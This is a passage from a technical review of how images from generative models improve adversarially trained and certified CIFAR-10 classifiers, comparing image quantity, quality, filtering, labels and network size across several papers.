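Here c(x) is the pseudo-label and α is the mixing factor, which in practice is the share of original images in each training batch. At α = 1 the method is ordinary adversarial training, and at α = 0 the robust classifier is trained without original images. Gowal and colleagues used the TRADES loss with ten attack steps. They measured robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 with a combination of attacks from AutoAttack and the MultiTargeted attack. On the five CIFAR-10 networks they tested with both this combination and AutoAttack at the same ε, the results differed by at most 0.13 points.

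For their simplest generator, they took the 5,000 training images in each class and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, to reduce each image from 3,072 values to 200 coordinates. For each class, they then computed the mean and covariance of these coordinates, drew 100,000 random points from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance, and converted the points back into pixels. The resulting million images are extremely blurry, with an FID of 117.62, and most don't resemble any object.

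Ten WRN-28-10 networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone had an average robust accuracy of 54.44%, with a spread of 0.39 points. Adding the blurry images helped whenever originals made up between 50% and 90% of each batch, and the gain was largest at 80%, where robust accuracy rose by 0.93 points. Training length can't explain the gain, because the number of training draws was the same. At 80%, each original image appears about 320 times instead of 400, and each blurry one about four times. The 0.93-point gain is probably a slight overestimate, because it comes from the best of several mixtures, but chance is unlikely to explain why every mixture from 50% to 90% originals helped.

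A mean and a covariance contain much less information than the images used to compute them, so the blurry images helped without adding any new information. However, robust accuracy fell when originals made up less than 50% of each batch.

### Why robust training depends on what images look like

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*, explain the benefit with a linear model. Suppose that inputs follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ, and that the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights θ₀, plus noise. For unaltered inputs, θ₀ is the best model whatever Σ is. The best model under attack is

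$$\theta_\varepsilon = (I + \lambda \Sigma^{-1})^{-1}\,\theta_0$$

where λ is a positive number that depends on the strength of the attack. In a direction where the inputs have variance s, the formula multiplies the weight by s/(s + λ). The robust model thus relies less on directions in which inputs naturally vary little, where a small attack can imitate a real difference. To find it, one has to know how inputs vary as well as how they relate to the output. Unlabelled images can help with the former, which ordinary training doesn't need.

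A generator fitted to the same data can estimate Σ more accurately than the data alone would allow if its design includes a correct assumption. Xing and colleagues give the example of a covariance matrix whose entries shrink with distance from the diagonal, so that inputs far apart are almost unrelated. An estimator that uses this assumption is more accurate than the sample covariance. Standard adversarial training has no simple way to use the assumption directly, but it can be used by training on samples from the improved estimate. Image generators are also designed for data in which nearby pixels are related, though nobody has measured how much of their benefit comes from this.

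The same theory divides the robust model's error into two parts, one from wrong pseudo-labels and one from unrealistic generated data. In ordinary linear or logistic regression, training on unlimited pseudo-labelled data only reproduces the classifier that assigned the labels. In adversarial training, that classifier's errors matter less, and the error from wrong pseudo-labels falls below the error of training on the original data alone. *Adversarial Training with Generated Data in High-Dimensional Regression* (2023) also reports that adding pseudo-labelled data beat using labelled data alone in simulations where the number of inputs was large relative to the number of labelled examples.

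Samples from a poor generator introduce a bias that adding more of them doesn't remove. A few samples can still help, because they reduce random error by more than they add bias. A large number can also help if each one gets a low weight in the loss, which would explain why the blurry images worked best at 20% of each batch. Xing and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell aeroplanes from cars with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images. Instead of generated images, they added real ones, half of them from the wrong classes. With all images weighted equally, accuracy under attack was 78.5% with 200 extra images, 76.1% with 2,000 and 86.2% with 18,000. The dip at 2,000 may be chance. With the best fixed weight, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 79.6% and then 87.5%.

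### Limited and unlimited capacity

Gowal and colleagues also asked when a classifier trained on generated images would be as robust as one trained on the true distribution. They stated four conditions:

- The ordinary classifier labels every realistic image correctly.
- The generator produces each kind of realistic image exactly as often as it occurs in reality.
- The generator never produces an image that lies within the perturbation limit of a realistic one but gets a different pseudo-label.
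- The generator has some chance, however small, of producing images in every region of the space of realistic images.

Training a network of limited capacity on generated images is equivalent to training it on real ones if the labels are correct and each kind of image appears as often as it does in reality. The frequencies matter because such a network can't classify every image correctly, and it tends to misclassify the kinds that are rare in its training data. If the generated frequencies are wrong, the network may misclassify images that are common in reality.

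A network with unlimited capacity can correctly classify every image the generator produces, even under attack, as long as no labels conflict. If the generated images also cover every region of realistic images and have correct labels there, the network is robust on all realistic images. The generator then doesn't have to match exactly how often each kind of image occurs, so a crude generator with full coverage is enough.

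The blurry images fit this idealised account only loosely. Each combines 200 patterns and so lacks the fine detail of photographs, and a million samples can't reach every region of a 3,072-dimensional space. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary. When Gowal and colleagues replaced their 95.68%-accurate labelling classifier with one that was 74.47% accurate, a WRN-28-10 trained with a million images from a good generator still reached 58.15%, compared with 60.73% with the better labels. A much larger WRN-70-16 reached 59.83% with the worse labels and 63.58% with the better ones.

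To test coverage, the researchers needed a "true" distribution they could sample freely, so they used the output of BigGAN, an image generator. They trained networks on 99% blurry images and 1% BigGAN images, increased the number of classes in that 1% from none to ten, and tested on unseen BigGAN images. Robust accuracy rose with the number of classes, but much more for large networks. With all ten classes, a WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points more robust than a small ResNet-18. When they instead raised the share of BigGAN images, the difference between large and small networks shrank. Larger networks can therefore make up for a poor generator to some extent, provided that the generator sometimes produces the right kind of image.

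### A bound based on distance

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, asked how much of a classifier's robustness on generated images carries over to real ones. They defined the robustness of a classifier h on a distribution P as the average distance from an image to the nearest point that h misclassifies:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h, P) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\inf_{h(x') \ne y} d(x, x')\right]$$

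If P is the real distribution, Q is the generated one and both contain the classes in equal proportions, then for every classifier

$$\left|\mathrm{Rob}(h, P) - \mathrm{Rob}(h, Q)\right| \le W(P, Q)$$

W is the conditional Wasserstein distance. It is computed by pairing the real images of each class with generated images of the same class so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible, then averaging over classes.

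To prove the bound, take a real image and its generated partner at distance c, and let r be the distance from the partner to the nearest misclassified point. Both images have the same label, so that point is also an error for the real image, and it is at most r + c away. Averaging over all pairs shows that robustness on real images can't exceed robustness on generated ones by more than W, and the same argument works in the other direction.

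This result separates the effects of data quantity and quality. A classifier trained on a finite generated set may be less robust on new generated images than on its training images, and a larger set reduces this drop. The further drop on real images is bounded by W, which more samples from the same generator don't change. Mixing in a share p of real images lowers that bound to (1 − p)W.

The bound is a worst case. Sehwag and colleagues proved that some pairs of distributions reach it for a given classifier, but a good training method might lose much less. The bound also concerns average distance rather than accuracy at a fixed ε. In addition, W is hard to estimate from samples of images.

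They therefore looked for a measure that they could compute. The obvious candidate is a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated images from real ones. But a ResNet-18 did this with at least 98.3% accuracy for all seven generators they tried, so its success can't distinguish good generators from bad ones. Their solution was to let an attacker alter the images. If two distributions are close, small changes are enough to make their images indistinguishable, and the discriminator's accuracy soon falls to 50%, the level of guessing. They trained a separate discriminator at each perturbation limit and computed the area between its accuracy A(ε) and that level:

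$$\mathrm{ARC} = \int_0^\infty \left(A(\varepsilon) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) d\varepsilon$$

A lower ARC is better. W is always at least four times ARC, so a high ARC proves that two distributions are far apart, but a low ARC doesn't prove that they are close. The case for using ARC therefore has to rest on experiments.

### Realism and coverage

To compare the generators, Sehwag and colleagues drew a million images from each and trained a ResNet-18 adversarially on each set alone. The table shows this network's robust accuracy on real CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, and the clean accuracy of a second ResNet-18 trained normally on the same images. DDPM is an early diffusion model. The others are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a discriminator can't distinguish from real ones.

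| Generator | Source of labels | FID | ARC | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | Classifier | 3.17 | 0.06 | 94.8% | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | Generator | 2.92 | 0.32 | 91.2% | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | Classifier | 12.96 | 1.09 | 92.3% | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | Classifier | 11.26 | 1.19 | 92.7% | 39.6% |
| DiffCrBigGAN | Generator | 4.30 | 1.30 | 87.4% | 33.7% |
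| NDA | Generator | 12.61 | 1.43 | 84.9% | 33.4% |
| DiffBigGAN | Generator | 4.61 | 1.55 | 86.7% | 32.4% |

ARC ranks all seven generators in the correct order of robust accuracy, while FID misplaces them by 1.7 ranks on average. WGAN-ALP has a far worse FID than DiffBigGAN, yet the network trained with its images was 11.1 points more robust. Seven generators on one dataset are a small sample, and the labels complicate the comparison. Three of the generators produce unlabelled images, which Sehwag and colleagues labelled with a 99.0%-accurate classifier. These three gave the highest clean accuracy. The other four may therefore have done worse partly because some of their images don't match the requested class, which neither FID nor ARC measures.

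The same ResNet-18 reached 48.7% when trained on the 50,000 real images, 4.4 points less than with the DDPM images. Gowal and colleagues found the same pattern with a WRN-28-10, which reached 58.43% on a million DDPM images alone and 54.44% on the originals alone. These results are the clearest answer to the information objection, because adversarial training worked better on the generated images even though everything in them came from the 50,000 originals, through a generator and a classifier trained on those originals.

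Gowal and colleagues measured coverage more directly by comparing 10,000 generated images with 10,000 training images and 10,000 test images, using Inception's features. For each generated image, they recorded whether its nearest neighbour was a training image, a test image or another generated image. Ideally, each group would account for a third. They also counted how many test images were the closest test image to at least one generated image. By this measure, real training images cover 52.27% of the test set. The last column of the table gives the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on the best mixture of original images and a million generated ones. VDVAE is a variational autoencoder, which turns random codes into images.

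| Source of images | Nearest neighbour is also generated | Test images covered | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 54.44% |
| Blurry (Gaussian) | 99.65% | 12.24% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 75.89% | 33.76% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 70.22% | 39.06% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 44.65% | 48.29% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 41.54% | 49.10% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

Coverage ranks the generators correctly, whereas FID ranks StyleGAN2 above DDPM. Even a very low FID doesn't rule out copying, so Gowal and colleagues ran the same test on mixup, which blends pairs of training images. The blends have a respectable FID of 7.71, but the nearest neighbour is a training image for 90.34% of them and a test image for only 3.91%. The blends add little to the training set, which may be why mixup doesn't improve adversarial training.

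Coverage doesn't explain the size of the gains, however. StyleGAN2 and DDPM differ by less than a point in coverage but by 2.56 points in robust accuracy. Coverage more than triples from the blurry images to BigGAN, but robust accuracy rises by only 0.62 points. The images were also treated differently. Gowal and colleagues generated five million images each with BigGAN and VDVAE and kept those that an ordinary classifier scored highest, which may have removed some of the variety.

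Varied images can thus help a little even when they look nothing like photographs. The three weakest sources added between 0.9 and 1.6 points, while DDPM added 6.3. A poor source can also add nothing. When Sehwag and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with StyleGAN images, it scored 52.5% under AutoAttack, slightly below the 53.1% of the published TRADES network, which used no generated images. With DDPM images it scored 60.6%. Gowal and colleagues had gained 3.73 points from StyleGAN2, perhaps because they chose the best mixture for each generator separately.

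### How many generated images?

Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on generated images alone, varying the number of images from DDPM and BigGAN. More images generally improved robust accuracy with either generator, but did not close the gap between the two. Training on BigGAN images gave 43.34% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, 15 points less than training on DDPM images. The BigGAN-trained network reached about 95% on new BigGAN images, probably because they vary too little, but most of that robustness did not carry over to the photographs in the test set. The difference in robust accuracy between new generated images and the test set was 51.61 points for BigGAN and only 5.74 points for DDPM.

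Sehwag and colleagues covered a wider range, from 2,000 to 10 million StyleGAN images. They chose StyleGAN because it was faster than DDPM, which took 23.8 hours on four graphics cards to generate a million images. They trained a ResNet-18 on generated images alone, once with all ten classes and once with only cars and trucks, and tested it on 100,000 other StyleGAN images and on the CIFAR-10 test set. Clean and robust accuracy on both test sets kept rising with the number of training images. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy by less and less, and with two classes and enough images the difference almost disappeared.

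These runs support the theory that robust training needs many examples, because StyleGAN can generate any number of images from a single distribution. But to keep the compute manageable, both training and testing used only four steps of PGD, a weak attack. Sehwag and colleagues also note that training compute rose almost in proportion to the number of images, so the larger runs probably also drew images more times during training.

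The best network of Gowal and colleagues, a WRN-70-16 trained for 2,000 epochs with 100 million DDPM images, reached 66.10% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The best earlier network without outside data, which had the same architecture, reached 57.14%. With a million images and 400 epochs, the new network had already reached 63.58%, so the first million images brought 6.44 of the 8.96 points gained. The other 2.52 points came from using a hundred times as many images and training five times as long, together. Newer diffusion models have since produced better results with fewer images. A million generated images also raised robust accuracy at the same ε from 30.03% to 33.49% on CIFAR-100 and from 56.83% to 60.90% on SVHN.

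The network trained with generated images reached 66.10% accuracy under attack, slightly above the 65.87% of the one trained with real images from Tiny Images. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 88.74% compared with 91.10%. Sehwag and colleagues obtained a similar result for certified accuracy. At an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, a WRN-28-10 trained with ten million DDPM images reached 66.2%, while Carmon and colleagues had reached 63.8% with their 500,000 real images. The generated set was about 200 times as large as the real one in the first comparison and 20 times as large in the second.

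## What happens when the number and the quality of generated images are varied separately?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues replaced the DDPM images used in earlier work with images from a better diffusion model, EDM ("elucidating diffusion model"). Their largest network reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, at the time the best result with or without outside images, though later networks have passed it. The paper also reports two series of smaller experiments. One varies the number of generated images, and the other varies their quality while keeping the number at one million.

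Both series use a WRN-28-10 with 36 million parameters, which Wang and colleagues trained with the TRADES loss for 400 epochs in batches of 512. Robust accuracy in this section means accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 unless otherwise stated. The five repeated runs had a spread of 0.12 points, so two runs with the same setup typically differ by about 0.17 points, and a difference below roughly 0.3 could easily be chance.

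### More images, same amount of training

Each epoch draws 35,000 generated images, so a run of 400 epochs makes 14 million draws, however many images are available. (With 20% originals, the share that Wang and colleagues preferred for larger sets, it would make 16 million.) The second column of the table is 14 million divided by the number of available images. The third column shows results for the network from the epoch that did best on 1,024 held-out images, and the last column shows results for the network at the end of training.

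| Generated images available | Average draws per generated image | Robust accuracy, best epoch | Robust accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 140 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 10 million | 1.4 | 64.19% | 64.28% |
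| 20 million | 0.7 | 64.27% | 64.16% |
| 50 million | 0.28 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

The first million generated images raised robust accuracy by 8.98 points, and the next 49 million raised it by 1.18. Increasing the number of images from 50,000 to 500,000 added 7.05 points, from 500,000 to five million added 1.29, and from five million to 50 million added 0.48.

The last of these steps adds fewer training images than the totals suggest, because each run makes only 14 million draws. At least 36 million of the fifty million images are never used, and the run with 20 million images leaves at least six million unused. The two runs therefore trained on similar numbers of unique images, and the 0.26-point difference between them may well be chance. The experiment tests up to about 14 million unique images, so it doesn't show what the other 36 million would have added.

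The last column shows the effect of the added images. Without them, the network trained on each original image 400 times, and its robust accuracy fell nine points between its best epoch and its last. With 200,000 generated images the drop was 0.8 points, and with 500,000 there was none. The best epoch also moved from 91 to 395 out of 400. Much of the early gain therefore came from preventing robust overfitting. Early stopping also prevents some of the damage, so 500,000 generated images add 8.4 points at the best epoch but 17.5 at the last.

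Changing existing images was no substitute for generating new ones. Wang and colleagues tried five heavier alterations of the training images when training with a million generated images, including blanking out patches and pasting part of one image into another. None did better than the usual small shifts and mirroring.

### Longer training makes more images useful

Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling-off after 500,000 images to the limited capacity of the WRN-28-10. Their longer runs suggest that 400 epochs were also too few. With 20 million images and batches of 2,048, the same network reached 63.69% after 400 epochs, 65.66% after 800, 67.14% after 1,600 and 67.31% after 2,400. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered the best score from 54.57% to 53.13%.

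By the end of the longest run, the network had trained on each original image 480 times, more often than in the 400-epoch run that overfitted badly. Yet it performed as well after its last epoch as after its best one. Repeating the originals hundreds of times is evidently harmless when most of each batch consists of images that are new or nearly new to the network.

The next table compares their runs of different lengths. Batch size and the share of original images are the same within each row but not between rows.

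| Epochs | Batch size | 1 million | 5 million | 20 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 512 | 63.35% | 64.05% | 64.27% | 64.53% |
| 800 | 1,024 | 63.96% | 65.40% | – | – |
| 1,600 | 2,048 | – | 66.34% | 67.14% | 67.17% |

Five million images beat one million by 0.70 points after 400 epochs and by 1.44 after 800. By 800 epochs, the network had trained on each image in the smaller set about 28 times and each image in the larger set between five and six times. After 1,600 epochs, 20 million images beat five million by 0.80 points, but 50 million added only another 0.03. By then, the network had trained on each of the 20 million images about three times and each of the 50 million slightly more than once. Using each image three times was therefore about as good as using fresh images, while using each one thirteen times, the average for the five-million set, was measurably worse.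 These are single runs, but they suggest that the useful number of images grows with the length of training.

Network size matters as well. With one million images, 400 epochs and the same batch size, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters reached 65.54%, 2.19 points more than the WRN-28-10. With fifty million images and 2,000 epochs, it reached 70.69%, about 3.5 points more than the best small network trained on that set. In this second comparison, the larger network also trained for longer and in smaller batches, so size explains only part of the difference.

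### Better images, same number

To vary quality, Wang and colleagues changed the number of sampling steps and trained a new WRN-28-10 on a million images from each setting. They did this for both a class-conditional EDM and an unconditional one, whose images a classifier labelled afterwards. They measured FID on 50,000 generated images.

| Sampling steps | FID, class-conditional | Robust accuracy | FID, unconditional | Robust accuracy |
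|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78% | 37.78 | 57.19% |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81% | 2.64 | 61.92% |
| 15 | 1.85 | 63.24% | 2.00 | 62.31% |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35% | 1.96 | 62.45% |
| 30 | 1.86 | 63.25% | 1.99 | 62.33% |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03% | 2.01 | 62.24% |

Wang and colleagues also measured accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, but some of those figures are hard to believe. With five sampling steps, accuracy is lower under PGD than under AutoAttack, although AutoAttack is the stronger test. With ten, accuracy under PGD is higher than at any other setting. Another version of the paper has the same values. The AutoAttack figures follow a much more regular pattern.

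Robust accuracy was 5.03 points lower with very poor images, generated in five sampling steps, than with images generated in ten, although even the five-step images were better than none. The difference between ten and twenty steps was 0.54 points, which is probably real because it is about three times the typical difference between identical runs. From 15 to 30 steps, the class-conditional scores stayed within 0.11 points of each other, and the difference between any two of them cannot be distinguished from chance. Still, the scores follow almost the same order as the FIDs in both series, including the slight decline after twenty steps. Either small differences in FID have small effects, or the runs vary less than the five repetitions suggest.

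Together, the two series of experiments show roughly how image quality trades off against quantity. Training on a million five-step images gave a result between those for 50,000 twenty-step images (55.71%) and 100,000 (58.85%). A million ten-step images (62.81%) did about as well as half a million twenty-step images (62.76%). So once images were fairly good, halving the number of sampling steps did about as much harm as halving the number of images. No plausible increase in the number of five-step images would have been an easy remedy for their lower quality.

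Another test improved only the procedure for turning noise into images, keeping the number of images and the diffusion model fixed. With an older unconditional model, this reduced FID from 10.06 to 4.03 and then 2.98, and robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and then 61.46%. The unconditional EDM, with an FID of 1.96, reached 62.45%. Equal drops in FID did not come with equal gains in robust accuracy. The last drop of about one point came with about the same gain as the seven points before it, though the last step also involved a different model.

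A generator can also improve because it was trained on more photographs. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, taken from ImageNet, so a generator trained on all of ImageNet brings in information from outside the smaller dataset. A WRN-28-10 trained without generated images had a robust accuracy of 21.56% on TinyImageNet. Adding a million images from an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%, while adding a million from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. The second run used a larger share of generated images, but that probably doesn't explain most of the eight-point difference.

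### Labels, or the choice of images?

At twenty steps, the class-conditional images had nearly the same FID as the unconditional ones but gave 0.90 points more robust accuracy. Even the ten-step class-conditional images gave 0.36 points more than the twenty-step unconditional images, despite having a worse FID (2.48 compared with 1.96). Some property of the images that FID doesn't measure must therefore affect robust accuracy.

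Labels are an obvious possible explanation, because FID ignores them. A WRN-28-10 with 96.15% clean accuracy labeled the unconditional images. But Wang and colleagues kept only the 100,000 images per class that this classifier was most confident about, and its labels on those are probably much better than 96% correct. The selection itself may therefore matter too, since a classifier that both assigns the labels and picks its most confident cases will tend to pick typical, easy images. Separating the two explanations would require relabeling one fixed set of images and training on both versions, which Wang and colleagues did not do.

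The same filter complicates the experiment on quantity. The set of one million class-conditional images is the top-scoring fifth of five million, but the larger sets are unfiltered. Going from one million to five million therefore changes the selection as well as the number, and probably puts back the four million images that the filter had rejected. Robust accuracy rose by 0.70 points, so those rejected images were useful on the whole. If filtering helps, training on a random million would have given less than the filtered million's 63.35%, and the effect of quantity alone is larger than 0.70 points. If filtering removes useful images near the class boundaries, the effect is smaller.

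### One million new images against 100 million old ones

Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10 had reached 63.38% robust accuracy with 100 million DDPM images and 2,000 epochs. Wang and colleagues reached 63.35% with one million EDM images and 400 epochs, and their clean accuracy was 3.62 points higher. These results don't show that one EDM image is worth a hundred DDPM images, because the earlier network can't have been trained on all 100 million. Its 2,000 epochs made 100 million draws in total, and some of those were of original images. Wang and colleagues also used class-conditional labels and smaller batches, and dropped CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another.

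A run by Pang and colleagues (2022) in the same comparison is a closer match. It used a million DDPM images, 400 epochs and batches of 512, and reached 61.51%, 1.84 points below the EDM run. The unconditional EDM reached 62.45%, about halfway between the two, so roughly half of the improvement may have come from better images and half from class-conditioning. However, the two papers' training recipes were not identical.

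The newer images had a larger advantage in long runs. After 2,000 epochs, the WRN-28-10 with 20 million EDM images reached 67.22%, 3.84 points more than Gowal and colleagues' network reached after the same number of epochs with 100 million DDPM images. The recipes still differed, but the bound of Sehwag and colleagues gives a reason to expect such a pattern. More samples don't reduce the generator's own error, so that error becomes a larger share of the remaining error as a run gets longer and uses more images.

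### The same question in certified training

AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it is worth checking the pattern with networks whose robustness one can prove. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe the most common method. It builds a network so that a change of a given size in the image can change the vector of class scores by at most L times as much. If F is that vector and y the class with the highest score, no change smaller than

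$$r(x) = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} F_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can alter the answer. The formula is for the ℓ2 norm, which measures a change by the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which r(x) is at least ε.

Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, trained four kinds of certified networks with images generated by Wang and colleagues. To avoid bias from filtering, they drew their one-million-image set at random from the unfiltered five million. This makes their comparison of one, five and ten million images cleaner than the one in adversarial training. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the longest runs. The first two networks use the ℓ2 norm with ε = 36/255, and the other two use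 the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255.

| Network | Epochs | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOT, large | 600 | 64.39% | 68.93% | 69.05% | 69.03% |
| GloroNet, large | 2,400 | 65.21% | 68.05% | 68.12% | 68.11% |
| SortNet without dropout | 6,000 | 36.50% | 41.76% | 41.52% | 41.78% |
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 1,600 | 34.00% | 37.53% | 37.20% | 37.03% |

The first million generated images raised certified accuracy by 2.8 to 5.3 points. Ten million images were no better than one million for three of the networks and half a point worse for the fourth. Altstidl and colleagues warn that a different random seed or a small change in settings can shift certified accuracy by half a point to a point, so little can be concluded from the differences between the three set sizes. Training length had a clearer effect, as it does in adversarial training. Going from 200 to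 600 epochs raised the large LOT network's accuracy from 67.34% to 68.93% with a million generated images, but lowered it slightly without them.

Repetition did not hurt these networks. GloroNet drew each of its million generated images about 84 times in 2,400 epochs and still did as well as with ten million. The adversarially trained WRN-28-10 had fallen 1.44 points behind after drawing each image only 28 times. This is probably because the limit on L restricts what certified networks can learn, so they can memorise much less. Altstidl and colleagues found almost no robust overfitting in them, never more than half a point.

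Altstidl and colleagues also found that generated images helped a network more if, without them, its clean accuracy was much higher on training images than on test images. When SortNet was trained with dropout, which makes memorising harder by randomly switching off parts of the network, this gap was 4.16 points and generated images raised certified accuracy by 1.60 points. Without dropout, the gap was 12.89 points and the gain was 4.27 points. They expect additional images to make no difference once there are enough to close the gap. If so, the number needed depends on the network, and the large, flexible networks used in adversarial training need the most.

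Other descriptions of certified training give more weight to quantity. Brau and colleagues write that certified accuracy improves monotonically with the number of generated samples, but the table above does not show this. They also cite Prach and Lampert's *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), where certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grew by about 5% with each doubling of the training set. Prach and Lampert suggest that this happens because the distance from a test image to the nearest training image also changes by a roughly constant amount with each doubling. If the rule held for generated images in the millions, going from one million to ten million would have added more than ten points to LOT's score, but it added only 0.1.

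### Better images and a light filter

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) varied the generator and the filter separately in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*. They compared EDM (FID 1.79) with an older diffusion model, IDDPM (FID 3.27). Their filter was much milder than Wang and colleagues' and removed only the 20% of images that a classifier rated least likely to belong to the requested class. The table shows certified accuracy in the ℓ2 norm at ε = 36/255, with equal numbers of real and generated images in each batch.

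| Generator | Filter | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDDPM | No | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| IDDPM | Yes | 75.9% | 47.6% |
| EDM | No | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| EDM | Yes | 76.5% | 48.5% |

The better generator added 0.5 or 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 or 0.9 on CIFAR-100. The filter added 0.3 or 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and more than a point on CIFAR-100. Hu and colleagues attribute the filter's larger effect on CIFAR-100 to the number of classes. With a hundred classes, the generator more often produces an image that doesn't match the requested one. This supports the view that labels matter in their own right. But the filter used a classifier first trained on 940 million outside images, so it could correct errors that a classifier trained on CIFAR alone might share with the generator.

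On CIFAR-10, the mix of original and generated images affected certified accuracy more than the generator or the filter did. Raising the share of filtered EDM images from half of each batch to three quarters increased certified accuracy from 76.5% to 78.1%. Training on generated images alone gave 75.4%, and training on original images alone gave 69.2%.

### Are generated images easier or harder?

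Hu and colleagues conclude that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, not because they are of better quality. A certified network has little capacity, and hard or atypical originals take up much of it. Adding easy images makes those originals a smaller share of the training data. Their evidence is that training accuracy rises faster on generated images than on originals.

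Wang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite view. In their adversarial training, a larger generated set lowered accuracy on the training images but raised it on the test images. They inferred that some generated images are hard to classify robustly. But a network also does worse on its training images when it sees each of them less often, because it can't memorise them. The fall in training accuracy therefore doesn't show that the images are hard, and Hu and colleagues' measurement is more direct.

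Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, also doubt that image quality is the most essential factor. They counted how many independent directions in a network's internal features are needed to keep 99% of its clean accuracy. An adversarially trained network needed 14 without generated images and 11 with them, which would fit the idea that generated images present the classes in a simpler form. This argument has a limit, because the poor quality of Wang and colleagues' five-step images led to a loss of more than five points. Among generators with an FID below about 3, it is more plausible that labels, difficulty or variety matter as much as realism.

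During adversarial training, Huang and colleagues also rewarded the classifier for making its internal features similar to those of the EDM that had generated the images. This added 2.44 points to a WRN-34-10 trained without generated images, and 0.74 and 0.55 points to a WRN-28-10 trained with one million and 20 million of Wang and colleagues' images, respectively. The method requires neither more images nor better ones. Its smaller effect alongside generated images suggests that the images already provide much of what a classifier can learn from the diffusion model's features.

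## How do quantity, quality and model size trade off in the measured scaling laws?

Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images and their quality one at a time, mostly with a single network. Bartoldson and colleagues varied both, as well as the size of the network, and fitted formulas to the results. These formulas, called scaling laws, predict a network's loss from its size and its training data, so researchers can use them to estimate the results of training runs that nobody has done.

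### Seven sets of images, eight networks

Bartoldson and colleagues generated seven sets of CIFAR-10-style images. They made five by varying the number of sampling steps in EDM, the diffusion model that Wang and colleagues had used. One came from PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models, and one from a diffusion model with discriminator guidance, in which a second network steers sampling toward more realistic images.

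| Generator | Sampling steps | FID | Images generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 | 30 million |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 | 30 million |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 | 100 million |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 | 30 million |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 | 100 million |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 | 100 million |
| Discriminator guidance | 20 | 1.65 | 100 million |

They then trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5, 10 and 30 million images from every set, and on 70 and 100 million from the four larger sets, for a total of more than 230 runs. All runs used the TRADES loss with ten attack steps, and none included original CIFAR-10 images. Each network saw nearly every image just once.

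To score a network, they attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 and computed the TRADES loss. A straight line converts this loss L into accuracy under the same attack quite precisely:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

A drop of 0.01 in the loss thus corresponds to a gain of about 0.75 points in accuracy. Accuracy under this PGD attack tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

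### A loss in three parts

The most useful of their formulas extends one that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to language models in 2022. In the original, the loss is a sum of three terms, A/N^α + B/D^β + E, where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on the quality of the images, which they defined as 1/FID. They replaced E, for example, with

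$$E' = \exp\left(\log E + \eta \log(1 + \text{Quality}^{-1})\right)$$

(They write ε for the exponent η, but ε already stands for the perturbation limit here.) Since Quality⁻¹ is just FID, and exp(η log u) is u^η, this simplifies to E(1 + FID)^η. B changes in the same way, with an exponent ζ, and the whole formula becomes

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\eta}$$

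The fitted constants are A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and η = 0.16.

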